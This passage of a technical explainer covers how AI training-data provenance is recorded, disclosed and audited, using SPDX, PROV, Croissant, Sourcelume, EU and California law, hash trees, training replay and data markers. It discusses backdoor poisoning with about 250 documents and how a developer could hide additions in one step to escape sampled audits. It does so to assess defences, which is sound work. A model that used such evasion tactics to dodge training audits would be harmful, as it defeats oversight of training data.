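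Software companies already publish a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Two SBOM standards now cover AI models and their datasets, CycloneDX since version 1.5 (2023) and SPDX through profiles added in version 3.0 (2024). Both let a developer link a model to the datasets used to build it. In 2023 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, began its Data Provenance Standards, which define fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. An SBOM can list individual files, but corpus builders pack many thousands of documents into one file, so the SBOM would still have no entry for a single document x.

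In SPDX licence expressions, OR resembles + and means that the user may choose between licences, while AND resembles · and means that all of them apply. The terms on x would be "CC-BY-SA-4.0 OR CC0-1.0" if both pages' labels were genuine. For v, the rewrite of the encyclopedia article and the blog post, an expression could join CC-BY-SA-4.0 and CC-BY-NC-4.0 with AND, although no licence for v satisfies both. These expressions don't record which page each licence came from, so a reader who learned that the mirror's CC0 notice was false could not tell from them which documents it affected.

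### The synthetic document as a graph

PROV, the vocabulary that Missier and Torlone used for data preparation, can describe single documents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013. According to W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the core of PROV has three types of thing. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a page or a model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. In PROV's own notation, the record for w could look like this:

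```
entity(d)
entity(e)
entity(m)
entity(w)
entity(prompt, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
agent(builder, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
activity(rewrite)
used(rewrite, d, -)
used(rewrite, e, -)
used(rewrite, m, -)
wasGeneratedBy(w, rewrite, -)
wasAssociatedWith(rewrite, builder, prompt)
wasDerivedFrom(w, d)
wasDerivedFrom(w, e)
```

The hyphens stand for a time the builder left out. In PROV, a plan is the steps an agent meant to follow, which suits the prompt. PROV also allows software to be an agent, but with m listed as an input, a program that collects everything the rewrite used will find m.

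This graph shows which model wrote w and which pages it read. It separates "used" from "derived" because an input may leave no trace in the output. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, m might read the blog post and take nothing from it. PROV has no test for this, so the builder has to decide. Lin and colleagues' experiments showed that finding out which sentences a model relied on takes a lot of computation, so a cautious builder would record a derivation from every page the model read.

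Derivation links also don't chain automatically. If m2 rewrites w into z, the record links z to w and w to the forum page, but W3C's rules for valid PROV records don't imply that z derives from the forum page. An auditor who distrusts that page can still follow the links one at a time, and should treat anything they find as a candidate for inspection.

### What the graph loses

The merged document x has the polynomial a + b. The document y, which prints the article and the mirror's copy side by side, has the polynomial a·b. In PROV, both come from an activity that used a and b, and both derive from a and from b, so their graphs are identical apart from the names. A reader of the PROV graph can list the sources of x but can't tell whether x would remain if the encyclopedia article were removed.

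Bourgaux and colleagues define joint use and alternative use as separate formal properties that a provenance method may or may not have. Core PROV represents both with the same pattern of links.

PROV is meant for describing the past, and W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains that PROV's relations are named to suit that purpose. A plus sign in a provenance polynomial, however, is partly a claim about something that didn't happen, namely that an item derivable from either of two pages would still exist if the crawler had missed one of them.

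A builder could record in PROV that two activities each generated x, one by copying a and the other by copying b, but the record would not show that either activity was enough by itself. W3C also allows several activities to generate one entity only if they do so simultaneously, which doesn't fit pages that a pipeline processed months apart.

The other candidate is the relation alternateOf, which links two descriptions of the same thing. The W3C primer applies it to copies of a file in two directories, so it would be correct for the encyclopedia article and its mirror. It would also be correct for two versions of a web page with different text, and under the validity rules every revision is an alternate of its original. A reader who took "alternate" to mean "interchangeable" could accept a tampered copy of the article as the original.

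### One more attribute

Users of PROV may attach attributes of their own to activities and links. One attribute on each activity is enough to carry sums and products:

```
activity(merge, [corpus:needs="any"])
activity(rewrite, [corpus:needs="all"])
```

No standard defines this attribute, and somebody would have to publish the small vocabulary behind the prefix "corpus". A program could then rebuild the polynomial. It starts at a document and finds the activity that generated it, then adds the inputs if any one of them is enough or multiplies them if all are required. It repeats this for every input that has its own inputs. The result is a + b for x and m·d·e for w. If a pipeline merges pages and rewrites the result in one step, the builder has to record that step as two activities.

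Each activity appears in the graph once, however many documents descend from its output. The graph is therefore a circuit of the kind Senellart recommends, and nobody has to multiply it out. Software that doesn't recognise the attribute can ignore it and still read the lineage from the links.

If the mixture repeats x, the builder has to store the number of copies as an attribute, because W3C's rules merge two statements that the same activity generated the same entity. A blocklist needs a label on its "used" link to show that it removes pages instead of contributing to them. PROV calls such labels roles and lets users define them.

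Exporting algebraic provenance to PROV has a precedent in databases. ProvSQL's *Provenance Export* documents a function that writes the system's provenance circuits as PROV-XML, one of PROV's file formats. A corpus builder would do better with a more compact format, since the graph for w takes more than 300 characters even with one-letter names. The equivalent log entry, with batch details stored separately, takes 56 bytes.

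### Croissant

Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets, can be used to publish the compact version. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.1 in January 2026. A Croissant file is written in JSON-LD, a text format for linked data, and describes a dataset's files, tables and columns so that software can load them. W3C's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (2024), a proposal from researchers at King's College London, describes how to write PROV graphs in JSON-LD.

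MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends PROV for provenance at every level from the whole dataset down to single values. In its finest example, a different person labelled each image, and a column in the data identifies that person. A corpus builder could use the same mechanism for two columns, one listing a document's sources and one holding its polynomial:

| Document | Sources | Polynomial |
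|---|---|---|
| x | a, b | a + b |
| w | m, d, e | m·d·e |

The Croissant file would define the columns once, and the values would stay with the data, so a provenance record of several terabytes needs only a short description. The first column matches an existing PROV relation, but the second needs a new term, as does the attribute above.

Croissant can also record licence terms in some detail. Its ordinary licence field accepts several licences but does not show whether the user may choose among them or must satisfy them all. For finer control, MLCommons recommends ODRL, a W3C standard for usage rules in which a permission can have several constraints. A separate permission can therefore represent each bundle of obligations worked out earlier.

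Croissant has the largest measured uptake of these formats. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata and that the large dataset repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed it in their pages. This is weak evidence that provenance is documented, because the specification requires a name, a licence, a creator and a few other fields but makes provenance optional, and a repository can generate a valid file from an existing data card. MLCommons also names Common Crawl as an adopter of version 1.1, but later in the same announcement lists it among the data providers for which there is "growing community interest" in such standards.

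### Sourcelume

A metadata file kept on one developer's website is easy to lose track of. Apache Sourcelume gives such records a shared registry. It became a top-level project in August 2026, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), and adds signing and publishing to existing standards for describing datasets.

Sourcelume has a record type for datasets that covers their origin, chain of custody and licences, and its developers have tried it on the sources of a Danish training corpus, DFM Mímir. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a newer record type for models. The model's producer lists each training dataset by its identifier, with the number of tokens used and their share of the total, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear regard an honest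 "undisclosed" as worth publishing, and it at least lets researchers count how many developers disclose what.

The record refers to datasets, so a producer could truthfully call it "complete" even if no one knows which pages went into w. The shares are still useful because an auditor who discovers a poisoned dataset could search the registry for every model trained on it, which a collection of PDF model cards doesn't allow.

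The Apache Software Foundation's Sourcelume project is young. For an event in October 2026, *Apache Sourcelume* (2026) invited newcomers to work on getting-started guides, documentation for programmers and small bugs. Sourcelume doesn't determine whether a producer's claims are true.

| Published record | Pages behind x | Whether x survives without a | Model and pages behind w |
|---|---|---|---|
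| Datasheet or data card | No | No | Perhaps the model |
| SPDX, CycloneDX or Data Provenance Standards | Datasets only | No | Perhaps the model |
| Sourcelume training record | Datasets only | No | Datasets only |
| Croissant, required fields only | No | No | No |
| Croissant with a column of sources | Yes | No | Yes |
| PROV graph | Yes | No | Yes |
| PROV or Croissant with the polynomial added | Yes | Yes | Yes |

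### What the law requires

Using any of these standards is voluntary, whereas the European Union and California oblige developers to disclose something about their training data.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A developer has to name the large public datasets it used, but can describe licensed data and user data in general terms and give amounts as broad ranges. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by amount of content. A small company can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer also has to name commercially available models that generated synthetic data for it.

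Such a summary might show that the forum's domain supplied text and that m wrote some of the training data, but it wouldn't show that m wrote w, or what m wrote it from. The blog would probably fall below the cut-off. The encyclopedia could be missing too, if the builder kept only the mirror's address for x and thousands of articles like it, and so counted all that text under the mirror's domain.

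The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve categories. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal note in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model, and that it could be enforced through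 the state's Unfair Competition Law. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can describe the data it added, but what it knows about the rest depends on what the original developer published.

The first disclosures gave little detail. Orr (2026) recounts in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI named publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. OpenAI did not tell copyright holders whether their works were included. A similar disclosure for the example corpus would group x with all other documents from "internet sources" and w with all other "synthetic data".

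Japan has chosen a non-binding code, issued in August 2026, which leaves the level of detail to developers.

### The dispute over disclosure

Some developers object even to summaries. The AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026. When Orr wrote in late October, xAI was appealing to the Ninth Circuit.

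The trade-secret argument has some force. Many developers start from the same Common Crawl archives, so a developer's competitive advantage can come from which pages it keeps and how often it repeats them, and a full list of documents would reveal both. *Olmo 3* publishes its data anyway, but its developers work for a non-profit institute. Developers also have a legal reason to be vague, because a detailed list could help copyright holders sue them. Orr observes that the lawsuits have made companies more secretive about their data.

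Rights holders want to know whether individual works were used in training. When the Commission published its template, a coalition of European authors', publishers' and music organisations called it a missed opportunity to protect their rights. They have a point, since a novelist can't tell from a list of large domains whether a model trained on her novel. Developers reply that listing every work would be too great a burden, but size is a weak excuse for a developer with a good provenance record. The addresses of all 38.7 billion pages in a pool like that of *Olmo 3* would take up about 3 terabytes, and a finished corpus has fewer pages. A developer that never kept the addresses has a stronger case, but only because it chose not to keep them.

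A better argument against publishing full lists is that they would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues could work out how much it would cost to buy lapsed domains and use them to poison a dataset because the dataset's list of addresses was public. A complete list would also show which forums and comment sections pass a developer's filters.

A lookup service would let developers meet much of the rights holders' demand without publishing the list. Software Heritage already runs one for source code. A service for a training corpus could let users search by text as well as by address. That matters for x, because a search for the encyclopedia's domain might find nothing if the builder had kept only the mirror's address. With document-level links, the service could also return anything made from the work, so the blog post's author would learn about w as well as e. To protect the mixture, the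 developer could leave out repetition counts and limit the number of searches. Heavy users could still reconstruct part of the corpus, and some developers would object to that.

Orr argues that even a detailed list shows what is in a dataset but not why, and that those reasons determine whose data developers include and whose interests they protect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, for example, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that developers build datasets through repeated, improvised adjustments but later document them as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides the points where they could have decided differently.

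Rights holders can reasonably answer that their claims depend on whether a work is in the corpus, whatever the reason. Orr's argument is stronger for people whose language or community is missing, because they have no entry to look up. If the builder logs each rule as it runs, these people can see in the provenance record that a language classifier rejected their pages, and at what score, but the record contains nothing about sites the crawler never visited.

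The log also records the rule without the reasons for it. An exact record of every page that Vinagre and colleagues' language classifier rejected would not show why they set its threshold at 0.799. PROV could hold the explanation if the people who chose the number wrote it down, since the plan attached to an activity is itself an entity and can have its own sources, such as meeting minutes or test results.

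## Checking whether a published record is true

None of these formats or laws stops a developer from publishing a false record. An auditor can test three claims about a record: that nobody has altered it, that the developer trained on the listed data, and that the developer trained on nothing else. The evidence gets weaker in that order. A short calculation can show that the record is unaltered. The auditor needs access to the training run to show that the developer used the listed data. Showing that the developer used nothing else requires ruling out documents that nobody has named, which the auditor can do only with some probability unless they repeat the whole run.

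### Hashes, trees and signatures

Hashes stored at the crawl let an auditor check one document at a time. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) covers the whole corpus with a single short value, the root. The builder hashes each document together with its row in the provenance record, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains. If H is the hash function, the tree for the example corpus could look like this:

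```
h1 = H(H(x), H(c))
h2 = H(H(d), H(e))
h3 = H(h1, h2)
root = H(h3, H(w))
```

Changing one letter of any document, or one term of its polynomial, changes the root. To prove that the forum page was in the corpus, the builder gives the auditor d, H(e), h1 and H(w), and the auditor recomputes the root from them. For a corpus of ten billion documents, such a proof needs only 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

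The auditor also needs to know whose root it is. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, explains in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* how to sign a record for a dataset or model. The dataset's publisher puts statements about it, including its hash, in a file called a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. C2PA first designed its standard for photographs and video. A photograph can hold its own manifest, but text datasets have no place for one, so the manifest goes in a separate file beside the data. If the dataset has many files, the manifest lists the address and hash of each.

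A model's manifest can list its training set as an "ingredient", with an address and a hash. For models with several releases, C2PA advises developers to treat each saved checkpoint as a separate model whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data. A reader can then follow signed links from a released model back to the hash of its corpus. These ingredient lists identify only whole files, but a builder could add the root of the hash tree to cover single documents.

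A signature shows who made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. One of C2PA's examples swaps the formats of two model files, and signing that manifest would preserve the mistake. If the mirror site signs its copy b along with the CC0 notice, the licence is still false, although the encyclopedia's contributors can prove who published it. Similarly, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that an intact chain of hashes in a training log rules out later edits but doesn't show that the claimed training procedure produced the log.

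### Re-running part of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that developers give an auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor repeats only chosen segments, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had suggested, and applies faster tests to the rest.

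One of these tests relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If the developer reported the true data, the improvement on each segment's text should be greatest at the checkpoint saved right after training on that segment. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

Choi and colleagues also compute the random seed for training from the hashes of all the documents. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a comma in any document changes both. This makes it very hard to invent a second corpus that would produce the same finished model.

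Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. Their tests could distinguish training segments that used all their listed data from segments that skipped 5% of it. The tests can't find added data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Re-running a segment reveals additions, because the resulting weights differ, but the auditor has to pick the right segment. They acknowledge that small additions can go undetected, so their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

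Re-running is also inexact on ordinary hardware, because processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and round differently. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum in OPEN-1B's training, so that different kinds of processor get identical results. They trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model for 80,957 steps over 400 billion tokens. They computed a hash of the model's state after every step and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step and compare the result. Training ran about five times slower than with optimised software, and auditors must rely on the developers' proprietary arithmetic library.

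If auditors replayed every step, they would show that the finished weights came only from the listed data, but one auditor can replay only a sample. Replaying eight random stretches of 100 steps covers about 1% of the run and, judging by the reported speeds, would take about eight days on one of the processors used for training.

Suppose the developer had secretly added 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the documents are scattered at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them falls in the eight stretches. But a single step holds more than a thousand windows of text, so all 250 would fit in one step, and the auditor would have only a 1% chance of finding them if the developer put them there. Concentrating the documents might make the backdoor less effective, but it isn't safe to rely on that.

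*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that does the checking during training. It signs a record of every update and links it to the previous record. Each record includes a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. The software also replays a random 1% of updates. In tests on models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

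An auditor can use the finished certificate to check whether the developer used a given text. In tests on a smaller model, the system almost always detected added data in the amount that poisoning requires, but the additions were spread evenly over the training run. The query also compares exact text, so a search for the blog post e would miss w if the model m had reworded e in producing w. The fast version makes the strong assumption that even a trainer with something to hide can't alter or imitate an obfuscated program running on its own machines.

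Fine-tuning runs are shorter and easier to sample. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) make a training provider seal its records before the auditor picks random steps to check, so the provider can't behave well only on those steps. They audited the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. If an auditor checks ten steps in a 200-step run, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 5% if the run contains one and 41% if it contains ten.

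Checking the steps with unusual reported values first speeds up audits for some faults but not others. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this approach cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the provider had skipped updates. Xia and colleagues designed their system to check every batch against a hash tree over the client's dataset. Their prototype omits this check, so it can confirm the arithmetic but can't prove that the batch came from the agreed data.

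### Attested hardware and mathematical proofs

Transcripts start from a finished corpus, but *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that can also cover data preparation. It runs each stage inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program's memory and signs a statement of which software ran there. The statement includes hashes of the stage's inputs and outputs, and of the earlier statements covering those inputs. An append-only hash tree stores the statements, so nobody can replace an old one undetected.

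For the example corpus, the system could show that a known deduplication program read a and b and returned x, but not that the mirror's licence notice was true. The developers tried it on fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, and on search tools built from models with about two billion parameters. Training overhead stayed under 8% in preliminary tests. Support for graphics processors, which do nearly all large-scale training, was still incomplete. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

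A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust by letting a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model gave a certain output, proofs of every training step, and proofs of some property of the training. Proofs of every step can tie a model to its listed data, but they are slow because a training run is long and each step depends on the one before.

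*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, even if each step were no larger than one of VGG-11's. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs less than a second per update, but for models with only 10 million parameters.

Liang and colleagues address an easier problem, in which a developer proves what score its model gets on a text. The developer must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof can confirm a claim about the model's performance, but not which data the developer used to train it.

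The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme closer to an auditor's needs. The developer commits to both the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed dataset and weights. If the dataset included its provenance polynomials, an auditor could in principle learn how many documents depend on the forum comment d2 without seeing any of them.

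| Method | Largest test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript tests, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation, plus any re-run segments |
| Exact replay, Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | About 5 times slower training |
| Signed records with replay, Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory |
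| Sealed fine-tuning records, Xia and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 200 steps | Replay of the chosen steps |
| Attested hardware, *Atlas* | About 2 billion parameters | Under 8% |
| Proof of every step, Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| Proof of a score, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

### What outsiders can test

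Without the developer's help, a checker has only the model to work with. They can try membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, usually from how well the model predicts the text. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that these tests should be judged by how many training texts they find while wrongly flagging very few other texts, for instance at most 0.1% of them. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

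For a commercial model, even the rate of wrong flags is unknown. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your* *Data*, explain that measuring it requires knowing how the model would treat the text if it had never trained on it. An outsider can't retrain the model to find out, and the usual substitutes all have flaws:

- **Texts published after training** differ in topic and style from older ones, so the model may predict the older text better without having seen it.
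- **Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date** are more alike, but the developer may have collected that site's pages a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.
- **Unpublished drafts** of the same text ignore the effects of publication. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still prefer them to a version with a hero named Leo Osborne, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter.

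Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests also often flag texts that only resemble a member of the training set. A test of the encyclopedia article therefore couldn't show whether the builder had taken it from page a or from the mirror. A test could also flag the blog post e when the model had trained only on w.

### A marker with known odds

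Site owners can avoid this problem by planting random text before the crawler arrives. Suppose the author of the blog post does the following:

1. Draw 1,000 nine-digit numbers at random and register a hash of the list with a third party.
2. Let a public source of random numbers pick one, and hide it in the page.
3. When a new model comes out, measure how well it predicts each of the 1,000 numbers in the same position on the page.
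4. Claim a match only if the published number is among the ten best predicted.

If the published number never reached the training data, the model is no more likely to rank it highly than any of the other 999. The chance that it ranks in the top ten is then at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with N equally likely candidates, the chance of a false match in the top k is at most k/N, however the developer trained the model. If the blogger's number ranks third, the evidence is stronger, since chance alone would put it in the top three only 0.3% of the time.

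The number must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Registering the list guards against a blogger picking a convenient number afterwards. If 500 bloggers each test a model that trained on none of their pages, about five will get a false match at the 1% level.

A valid test can still fail to detect that a model was trained on the marked text, and marking one page is probably not enough. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added the same random string to many documents. In small models, the signal grew with the number of documents but levelled off above about 200. They also tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on hash codes that happened to be in its training data, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. So the blogger would do better to put the number on a hundred pages or more.

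Processing can remove the marker. An extractor may drop hidden text, and paraphrasing removed nearly all artificial strings in Graf and colleagues' test, so a marker on e would probably not reach w. A lost marker makes the test miss a real match but can't cause a false one.

The blogger's test also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a test that needs only generated text. It checks whether secretly chosen pairs of words occur together unusually often and controls the chance of a false match in a similar way.

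A match for a page that the list omits is strong evidence that the list is incomplete, but negative results cannot show that it is complete, however many there are.

### An audit of the example corpus

Suppose the five documents belong to a much larger corpus, and the builder agrees to an audit. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Obtain the signed root before training starts, and recompute it from the published record afterwards.
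2. Take a random sample of documents, fetch their source pages from the crawl archive, and rerun extraction and merging. Search the archive for other pages with the same text.
3. Ask the rights holders of the sampled pages to confirm the licences.
4. Rerun the model m with the logged prompt, pages and seed for the sampled synthetic documents.
5. Once the builder has sealed the training transcript, replay about 1% of it in randomly chosen stretches.
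6. Invite site owners to test their markers on the finished model.

If 1% of all records are faulty, a sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record, but almost no chance of including x in particular. The table assumes that the auditor has sampled the documents concerned.

| Omission | Would the audit catch it? |
|---|---|
| The builder deletes comment d2 from the record after a complaint | Yes, the root no longer matches |
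| The record for x leaves out the mirror's page b | Yes, if the archive holds b |
| The record for b leaves out the article's share-alike terms | Yes, if the encyclopedia answers |
| The record for w leaves out the blog post e | Perhaps: the rerun gives a different text, but rounding can cause that too |
| The builder trains on an unlisted dataset throughout the run | Yes, almost any replayed stretch reveals it |
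| The builder adds 250 unlisted documents in one step | No, in about 99% of audits |
| The builder uses an unlisted site that planted markers | Yes, if enough markers survive processing |
| The developer of m leaves a poisoned source out of m's own training record | No, unless that developer agrees to an audit as well |
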